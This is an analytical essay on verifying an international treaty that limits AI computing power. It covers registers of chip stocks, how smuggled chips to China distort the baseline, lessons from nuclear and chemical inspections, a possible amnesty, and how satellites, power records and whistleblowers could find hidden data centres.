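Each country would have 120 days to find these groups of chips, gather them into declared sites and submit a register of their location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't write chips off and keep them.

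Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold. So would a single eight-chip B200 server, which is equal to about 20 H100e. The 32 servers that Moonshot allegedly rented in Qingyang would therefore belong on China's register. The four A100s that a state institute bought would not, unless the institute kept them with enough other chips to exceed the threshold.

The draft explains its threshold by how long a forbidden training run would take. It also sets out a schedule for bringing chips under monitoring, starting with the largest sites:

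| Size of installation, H100e | Under monitoring by | Time needed for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The two columns nearly match, so authorities who kept to the schedule would reach each installation at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. But the schedule gives authorities two years to deal with the smallest groups, while the treaty text requires countries to find and gather all of them within 120 days. The schedule seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues think installations of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but it is unclear how easy those of 1,000 are, and anything below 100 may be quite difficult.

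Gathering the chips would make the count easier to maintain. Large data centres could stay where they are, but chips in installations below 1,000 H100e would move to monitored buildings, where their owners could still use them remotely. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, and owners would find it harder to move servers between warehouses before an inspection.

Chips are easier for a rival to disable when they are gathered together. The draft treats this as an advantage because it discourages countries from breaking the agreement, but a government that doesn't trust the others may see it as a reason to keep some chips off the list. Governments have accepted a similar risk before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

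### What smuggling does to the records

Nvidia's sales figures already include smuggled chips, so smuggling doesn't affect the estimate of the world total, but it makes it harder to divide that total among countries. If inspectors find 10,000 fewer chips in Malaysia than sales records show, negotiators can't add the missing chips to China's count without evidence that they went there, and China can deny having them.

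Scher and colleagues rate supply chain records as very useful to foreign inspectors for installations of every covered size. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Smuggled chips probably passed through such channels too, but the traceable part of their route ends too early to show who has them. Their draft includes a separate plan for monitoring the black market, and they estimate that smugglers have already taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

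Ordinary losses make smuggled chips harder to notice. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 91,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips would fail each year. If owners discarded them without records, the number of unaccounted-for chips would grow each year by about a third of the number Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025.

The total number of Chinese-made chips is uncertain. Inspectors would have to reconstruct past production from factory records, and small uncertainties in those records can lead to large ones in the total. For example, a hypothetical plant that processed 20,000 silicon wafers with room for 60 chips on each would have made 480,000 working chips if 40% passed testing, and 600,000 if 50% did. A government could therefore hide 120,000 chips by reporting a pass rate of 40% when the true rate was 50%.

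A government acting in good faith may also make an incomplete declaration. China's authorities can order companies to report their chips, but some chips have unlikely owners, such as the drone distributor that bought B300 servers from a drinks company. Beijing has also told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, so any that kept buying them might not want to report it. The United States has a similar problem with its own stock, since one of its agencies was still trying to map Chinese rentals of American chips in August 2026.

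People who know where smuggled chips are have good reasons not to disclose this. Owning one is legal in China, but investigators can use its serial number to trace the first buyer and then the middlemen, who could go to prison in the United States. The owner risks being added to the Entity List and losing its supplier.

### The arithmetic of cuts

A baseline error that looks tolerable at the start becomes much more serious as countries make cuts. If a country declares D chips and hides H, and then cuts its declared chips by a fraction c, the hidden share of what remains is

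H / (H + (1 − c) × D).

Epoch AI estimates China's lawful and domestic chips at 1.2 million H100e. If China declared all of these and hid all of its smuggled chips, the hidden chips would be 19% of the total at the low estimate of 290,000 H100e. That share would stay the same if the agreement only froze the stock. It would rise to 33% if the declared stock were cut by 50%, to 71% after a 90% cut, and to 96% after a 99% cut.

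The next table shows the effect of a 90% cut under the low, central and high estimates of smuggling. It assumes that the rest of the world declares all its computing power and also cuts it by 90%, starting from the same world total of 22 million H100e.

| Hidden in China, H100e | Hidden share before | Hidden share after | Real cut in China's total | Rest of world's lead before | Rest of world's lead after |
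|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 71% | 72% | 14 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 35% | 85% | 58% | 11 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 93% | 39% | 7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

With the high estimate, a nominally equal cut would remove nearly all of the rest of the world's lead over China. This is a worst case, since some owners would declare their smuggled chips and a scattered stock is less useful than a single large one. But American negotiators would have to consider it, and Chinese negotiators would have the same worry about undeclared chips in the United States. The problem remains with the newer figures. If China now has 3.6 million H100e on its own territory and a third of that was smuggled and stayed hidden, hidden chips would make up 83% of what remained after a 90% cut in declared chips.

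Governments could also start with the error they would accept and work out how complete the count must be. For hidden chips to make up no more than 10% of the computing power China has left after a 90% cut, China could hide only about 13,000 H100e, so its original declaration would have to be nearly 99% complete. None of the smuggling estimates comes close to that precision.

No technical rule sets the right tolerance at 10%. Daley compares the choice with talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Negotiators on AI could likewise choose a smaller cut, or a freeze, because the baseline is too poor to support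 a larger one.

Percentage cuts also give countries a reason to declare too many chips. Suppose a country declares 1.2 million chips, including 200,000 broken ones. A 50% cut requires it to remove 600,000. If it removes the broken ones first, it keeps 600,000 of its 1 million working chips, a real cut of only 40%. The draft treaty's rule on broken chips would make this easier if an agreement combined it with percentage cuts. A fixed ceiling avoids the problem because declaring extra chips would only bring a country closer to its limit.

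### What happened to other baselines

Some treaties have covered weapons that were easy to count. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships to be scrapped by name, and battleships were too large to hide. Counting has been much harder for nuclear and chemical inspectors.

Nuclear accountants use the term "material unaccounted for" for the difference between the amount of uranium or plutonium in a plant's records and the amount that staff measure there. The figure is rarely zero, because some material sticks to pipes or leaves in waste, and every measurement has an error. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account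 of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired. Of the 111.4 tonnes, 2.8 tonnes (2.5%) were unaccounted for, which is 350 times the IAEA's amount for one bomb. This shows how poor a baseline can be even when a government is counting its own material, though it doesn't mean that anyone stole the plutonium.

South Africa is the most encouraging case. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. To check whether its declaration of highly enriched uranium was complete, IAEA inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much it could have produced. Their estimate didn't match the declaration at first, and it took them until 1993 to conclude that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's history. Production records can therefore support a claim of completeness, but the check took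 about two years, with a cooperative government and one main plant.

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, which separation removes, so IAEA inspectors could use the ratio of the two to date the separation. Their samples pointed to separations in several different years. The inspectors knew that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing amount was a few grams or several kilograms. When the IAEA asked to visit two sites that might hold waste from the separations, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody has resolved the discrepancy. An audit of AI chips could easily end the same way, with proof that some are missing and no way to tell how many.

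**Syria** joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed and destroyed. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it more than a dozen times over the following years. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the chemical weapons inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible. Destroying the declared stock greatly reduced what Syria had, but it also meant that whatever Syria had left out of the declaration made up most of what remained, as in the arithmetic above.

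Baker's review of the nuclear record finds the same weakness on a larger scale. The IAEA's early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors wider access, and the strongest version of the system has had no known major failure. Baker notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. This is a good argument for starting a chip register now, even with large gaps, instead of waiting for an agreement that needs a complete register.

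### How chips differ from plutonium

In some ways chips are much easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers rather than a bulk material in which one gram looks like another. Recent Nvidia models also hold secret keys that are hard to copy. An honest count needn't have any measurement error. Most of the world's AI computing power is also only a few years old, so the sales records and the people who remember the sales are still available. A chip's model also limits its age, since a B300 can't have been smuggled before Nvidia started making them.

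Hidden chips also lose value over time, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. The chips become less important mainly because newer ones are better and more numerous. If the world's stock grew to 100 million H100e, the 660,000 estimated by Epoch AI would fall from 3% of it to less than 1%. Physical wear has a smaller effect. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, about 98% of a hidden stock would still work after five years, though smuggled chips may fail faster without proper support.

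Scher and colleagues argue that negotiators should track old chips as well as new ones, because the danger they want to prevent depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right about an agreement like theirs. Old chips become unimportant only while companies keep making large numbers of better ones. A strict limit would prevent that, so hidden chips would keep their relative value for years. Negotiators could worry less about hidden chips under a looser agreement that let production continue.

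### An amnesty for smuggled chips

If owners hide smuggled chips because they fear punishment, governments could promise not to punish those who declare them. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar approach, though not an amnesty, in which governments could pay people to hand in chips or offer benefits such as cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored buildings.

An amnesty would need promises from several governments. The United States would have to agree not to use a declared serial number as evidence or as grounds for sanctions. China would have to protect companies that had ignored its instructions about Nvidia chips. Singapore and other countries along the smuggling routes have their own fraud laws, so an American promise would not protect a middleman there.

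The benefit of an amnesty could be large. If smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100e and their owners declare 80% of them under an amnesty, China's declared total would rise to about 1.73 million H100e and the hidden part would fall to 132,000. After a 90% cut in declared computing power, hidden chips would make up 43% of what remained, compared with 85% without the amnesty.

An amnesty would reward smuggling. Companies that obeyed the rules would see their competitors keep smuggled chips, and smugglers would expect another amnesty later. News of the negotiations could also start a rush, because buyers would pay more for chips that were about to become legal. Even at Epoch AI's estimated pace for 2025, smuggling would add 480,000 H100e during a year of talks. Governments could limit the rush by excluding any chip first sold after the talks became public, since Nvidia's records show when it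 first sold each chip.

Governments would also struggle to set a price for chips that owners hand in. A company that paid $3 million for a B300 server in Shenzhen won't surrender it for the US price of around $600,000, but paying the Chinese price would mean covering the smugglers' mark-up. Letting owners keep their chips in monitored buildings would be cheaper, at least until a cut in the limit required them to give some up.

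An amnesty could also damage criminal cases. American prosecutors are preparing to try Yih-Shyan Liaw in March 2027, and they would not want people who supplied Chinese buyers to gain immunity by making a declaration. Governments could limit the amnesty to owners and leave suppliers open to prosecution, but suppliers would then have a strong reason to urge their customers to stay silent. Governments could avoid this by keeping the register from prosecutors. Baker and colleagues note that privacy-preserving technology could protect declarations of who owns computing power. In principle, an international body could use it to match serial numbers against production records and tell governments only how many chips were still missing.

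South Africa's experience suggests that letting holders declare what they have without admitting a breach can help. The country had built its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so disclosing them in 1993 did not mean confessing to a breach. A narrow amnesty, for owners only and with an early cut-off date, would probably lead Chinese companies to declare many of the chips they hold for ordinary business, because they want spare parts, support and legal certainty. It would do little to reveal chips that a government had decided to keep for a secret project.

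## What hidden chips could do under an agreement, and how they might be found

How much a secret stock of chips matters depends on what an agreement forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which cap the size of a training run. The strictest cap, in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is 10²⁴ operations, and the two loosest are 10²⁷. For comparison, California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but doesn't ban them.

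One H100e can perform about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second. Training uses only part of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The table assumes 35%.

| Size of training run, operations | H100e needed to finish in 90 days | H100e needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 180 | 45 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,800 | 450 |
| 10²⁶ | 18,000 | 4,500 |
| 10²⁷ | 180,000 | 45,000 |

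Even the low estimate of smuggling to China, 290,000 H100 equivalents, would be enough to break any of these limits within 90 days if one owner had all the chips. Breaking the strictest limit in that time would take 23 eight-chip H100 servers.

Modifying an existing model through further training takes less computing power than training a new one, so the draft treaty sets a lower cap for it, 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep outside a monitored building, would reach that cap in about 100 days.

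### What the missing Megaspeed chips could train

Epoch AI's figure for the chips missing from the Megaspeed audit, 111,000 H100e, is a useful test case. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they could perform

111,000 × (2×10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (7.8×10⁶) ≈ 6×10²⁶ operations.

That is six times California's threshold and 600 times the draft treaty's cap. These chips would reach the treaty's cap in under four hours. The total is also more than 100 times the roughly 4×10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues estimate went into DeepSeek-R1.

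The comparison with today's leading models is less certain because developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. If the largest runs have kept growing four- or fivefold a year, as they had before, the newest models took several times as many. In that case, the missing chips could have trained a leading model of 2025 in 90 days, but probably not one of late 2026.

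The calculation assumes that one owner got all the chips, put them in one data centre with fast links and ran them without a break. Nvidia says it later found substantially all of them, so this is an illustration, not a claim about Megaspeed. At 50% utilisation, the result would be 8.6×10²⁶. Training with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones would halve the original result to 3×10²⁶. Poor networking that cut utilisation to 10% would reduce it to 1.7×10²⁶, which is still above 10²⁶.

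Developers use a lot of computing power on experiments, so a secret project would need more than enough for one successful training run. It would also need engineers, data and around 100 megawatts of electricity.

### Does the threat grow or shrink?

A hidden stock gets no new chips, and some of its old ones fail each year. If a fraction f fails annually and better algorithms let each chip achieve g times as much as the year before, then after t years the stock is worth

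N × ((1 − f) × g)ᵗ,

where N is its original size. Failures matter little at the normal rate of 0.45% a year, but hard use without spare parts might raise the rate to, say, 10%. That would leave 59% of the chips working after five years.

Better algorithms can easily outweigh the loss of chips to failure. If 10% of the chips fail each year, the stock still becomes more dangerous if algorithms improve by more than about 11% a year. If better algorithms doubled what each chip could do every year, the surviving chips could do 19 times as much after five years as the whole stock could at the start. This is a strong argument for restricting research as well as chips, as the draft treaty does, although research is harder to define and monitor.

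The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a scenario by AI forecasters in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The plan relies on newer, legal chips to make a hidden stock less important. Legal computing power keeps growing while governments hold back new algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not chips. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn all of them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

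The owner of a secret stock of chips might not need to train a model, because they could steal a finished one. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2×10¹¹ operations per token. At 10% utilisation, 111,000 H100e could run it at around 110 million tokens per second, enough for two million copies each writing 50 tokens per second. Limits on training would not prevent this, so an agreement would also have to protect the most capable models from theft.

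### What satellites can see

A data centre with 100 megawatts of servers has to remove 100 megawatts of heat. Its cooling equipment, substations and generators are often outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much analysts can learn from such images of two very large sites.

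The developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that it had completed the steel structures for its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. But a picture from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only around August. Khazna first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the first phase. The pictures are better evidence of progress than the company's announcements.

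The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which housed about 200,000 AI chips. Analysts estimated from the size of a new substation that it would supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the local utility's figure. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. A satellite image from October showed 12.

Estimating the site's total power was harder. Epoch AI's method, which counts cooling units and estimates their capacity, gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The gap between the low and high estimates is three times the power the missing Megaspeed chips would need. A government could therefore hide a large stock of chips inside a known data centre, and pictures of the roof would not reveal it.

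Both case studies began with a known location. The Federation of American Scientists says that ordinary satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings look like other industrial sites. Commercial pictures start at about $15 per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost at least $140 million, although governments have their own satellites.

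Infrared images could help because they show heat directly. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 metres. The chips' owner can disguise where the heat comes out but can't avoid producing it. But factories also produce heat, so analysts would still need other evidence.

How easily a site can be found depends mostly on its size. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site that size could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but would normally have a row of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100e would have the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100e would fit in a 12-metre container.

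The 10-megawatt figure rests mainly on one test of an automated classifier. The classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones, but the sample is too small to establish a precise limit. Intelligence agencies may be better than public researchers at finding data centres. But according to the study, deliberate concealment could hide 10,000 H100e, and even 100,000 can't be ruled out, though hiding that many would be difficult.

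### Electricity, suppliers and people

Most businesses use less electricity at night, but AI servers can run around the clock. An investigator with a power company's records could look for large customers whose use hardly varies. This works better for big sites because there are fewer of them. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

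Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The United States has identified 137 of them, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. If investigators screened a million customers and 0.1% looked suspicious, they would still have 1,000 sites to check. They would need the utility's cooperation, which a government running a secret project would be unlikely to allow.

Inspectors could also track equipment purchases, since a large installation needs chillers, transformers and fast network switches. Chillers reveal little on their own because hospitals buy them too, but inspectors should visit a company that orders thousands of high-speed switches and has no known data centre. Suppliers' records would be most useful for finding new sites, and much less useful if the equipment was bought years earlier or made by a company controlled by the government being inspected.

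People may be the best source on small or well-disguised sites, because they don't have to recognise a building from outside. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's consent, but third parties may struggle to check their evidence.

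The chance that someone reports a hidden project depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 50 people and 87% with 200. If fear or loyalty reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance with 200 people falls to 18%. Their decisions would not really be independent, because a government that chose its staff carefully and threatened their families could silence nearly everyone at once.

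### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and looking for secret data centres. They expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and secret data centres may be hard to detect. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, since a data centre matters only because of the work its chips do.

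*How to Catch a GPU* reaches a similar conclusion by examining which part of an agreement would fail first as violations require less computing power. Inspectors can monitor a known chip however small the limit is, but a hidden site becomes harder to find as it shrinks. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for those missing from the count when the agreement began. That incomplete starting count is the weak point of this approach, so governments would still need to search for buildings.

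Spreading chips across many sites makes them harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. The 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed example would fill ten such sites. Each would use about 10 megawatts, the level at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which an evader connects thousands of sites that are each too small to need registration. MIRI's draft treaty already banned this, but inspectors who found one site would have struggled to prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI simulated such training by extrapolating from published experiments, then proposed a second limit on unregistered sites of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An owner could then keep only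 nine H200s at an unregistered site instead of 16, because an H200 has more memory than an H100.

According to MIRI, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Dispersal therefore makes a project harder to see from above but increases the number of people who could report it. MIRI concludes that such a project would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems reasonable for a project with tens of thousands of sites, but the argument is weaker for one with ten medium-sized sites.

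### Putting numbers on a secret project

Most of this research uses judgment to rank ways of detecting secret projects and does not estimate how likely each way is to work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, for example, orders its 28 mechanisms by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. The AI Futures Project does estimate these chances, but says its team disagreed about secret projects and remains very uncertain.

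The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before an agreement, could secretly obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval). This assumes that the United States carries out the plan well but doesn't get unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. That is far more than 1.4% of today's stock, so the estimate assumes the stock will be much larger when the agreement starts.

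For an agreement made now, the percentages look too low. They would amount to 22,000 to 308,000 of the 22 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's range for smuggling alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many owners would probably declare their smuggled chips, but a government that wanted to hide some would still have many available.

The AI Futures Project also estimates that, once AI systems do most AI research, a tenfold cut in computing power would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the plan, says that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

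The result depends heavily on what the project is compared with. If we extend the same rule, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would progress about 26 times more slowly than one that had them all, though no developer does. The 111,000 H100e in the Megaspeed example are about a sixth of what xAI had at the end of 2025, and by this rule a project using them would progress only about four times more slowly than xAI.

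Research on nuclear weapons offers a more formal model. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) calculates the risk from secret programmes over a period T as

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(Dₜ)] dt,

where λ is the rate at which countries start secret programmes and Pr(D) is the chance of detection. If countries start one programme every ten years on average and inspectors detect 90% of them, the result after a decade is 0.1. At 50% detection it is 0.5. (Strictly, these are expected numbers of undetected programmes, although the paper calls R a probability.)

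The model calculates the chance of detection from an index of the technological contest between detection and concealment, with an assumed 50% chance when the index is zero. The strength of the index's effect is set to match the IAEA's target of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material. The 90% figure is a goal for inspectors, not a measured success rate, and nobody has a comparable record for AI chips.

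Neither model directly shows whether inspectors would find a project in time. If they had a 50% chance of finding it in any given year, they would have only a 16% chance of catching a 90-day training run while it was under way. But the Federation of American Scientists says most data centres take 18 to 30 months to plan and build. If inspectors could also detect the project during two years of construction, their chance of finding it before the run ended would rise to 79%. They would lose most of that advantage if the project moved into an existing building.

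### Is imperfect detection enough to deter cheating?

A government deciding whether to cheat would weigh the gain from success, G, against the loss if caught, L. If it simply compares expected gains and losses, a chance of detection p deters it when

p > G / (G + L).

If a government would gain as much from secretly using hidden chips as it would lose by being caught, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching it to deter it. If the loss is nine times the gain, just over 10% is enough. But a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance may put the gain at nine times the loss, and then even an 89% chance of being caught would not deter it.

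Scher and colleagues would address this with a severe penalty. Their draft starts with measures such as sanctions and allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. That threat works only if it is believable, and countries may hesitate to attack a nuclear power over ambiguous evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what should happen after detection, although deterrence depends on it.

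Several imperfect methods together may deter better than any one of them alone. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88%. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of checks as largely independent, but some would probably fail together against hidden sites. For instance, a small, loyal workforce would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

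A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain from joining and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still slow the United States. This is a good reason for China to join, but not to cheat, since it would get the same benefit by complying. Cheating would also put that benefit at risk, because the agreement could collapse if inspectors exposed the project. The reader's argument is stronger if China expects other countries to keep to the agreement even after catching it cheating.

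Another commenter there accepts that China would "cheat at the margins" and eventually leave, but suggests the agreement could still be worthwhile if it gave safety researchers several more years. On this view, inspectors can tolerate some cheating as long as they keep secret projects too small to succeed first. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that governments should aim to finish what they need the agreement for within a decade or two, before ordinary research hardware becomes powerful enough to train a dangerous model.
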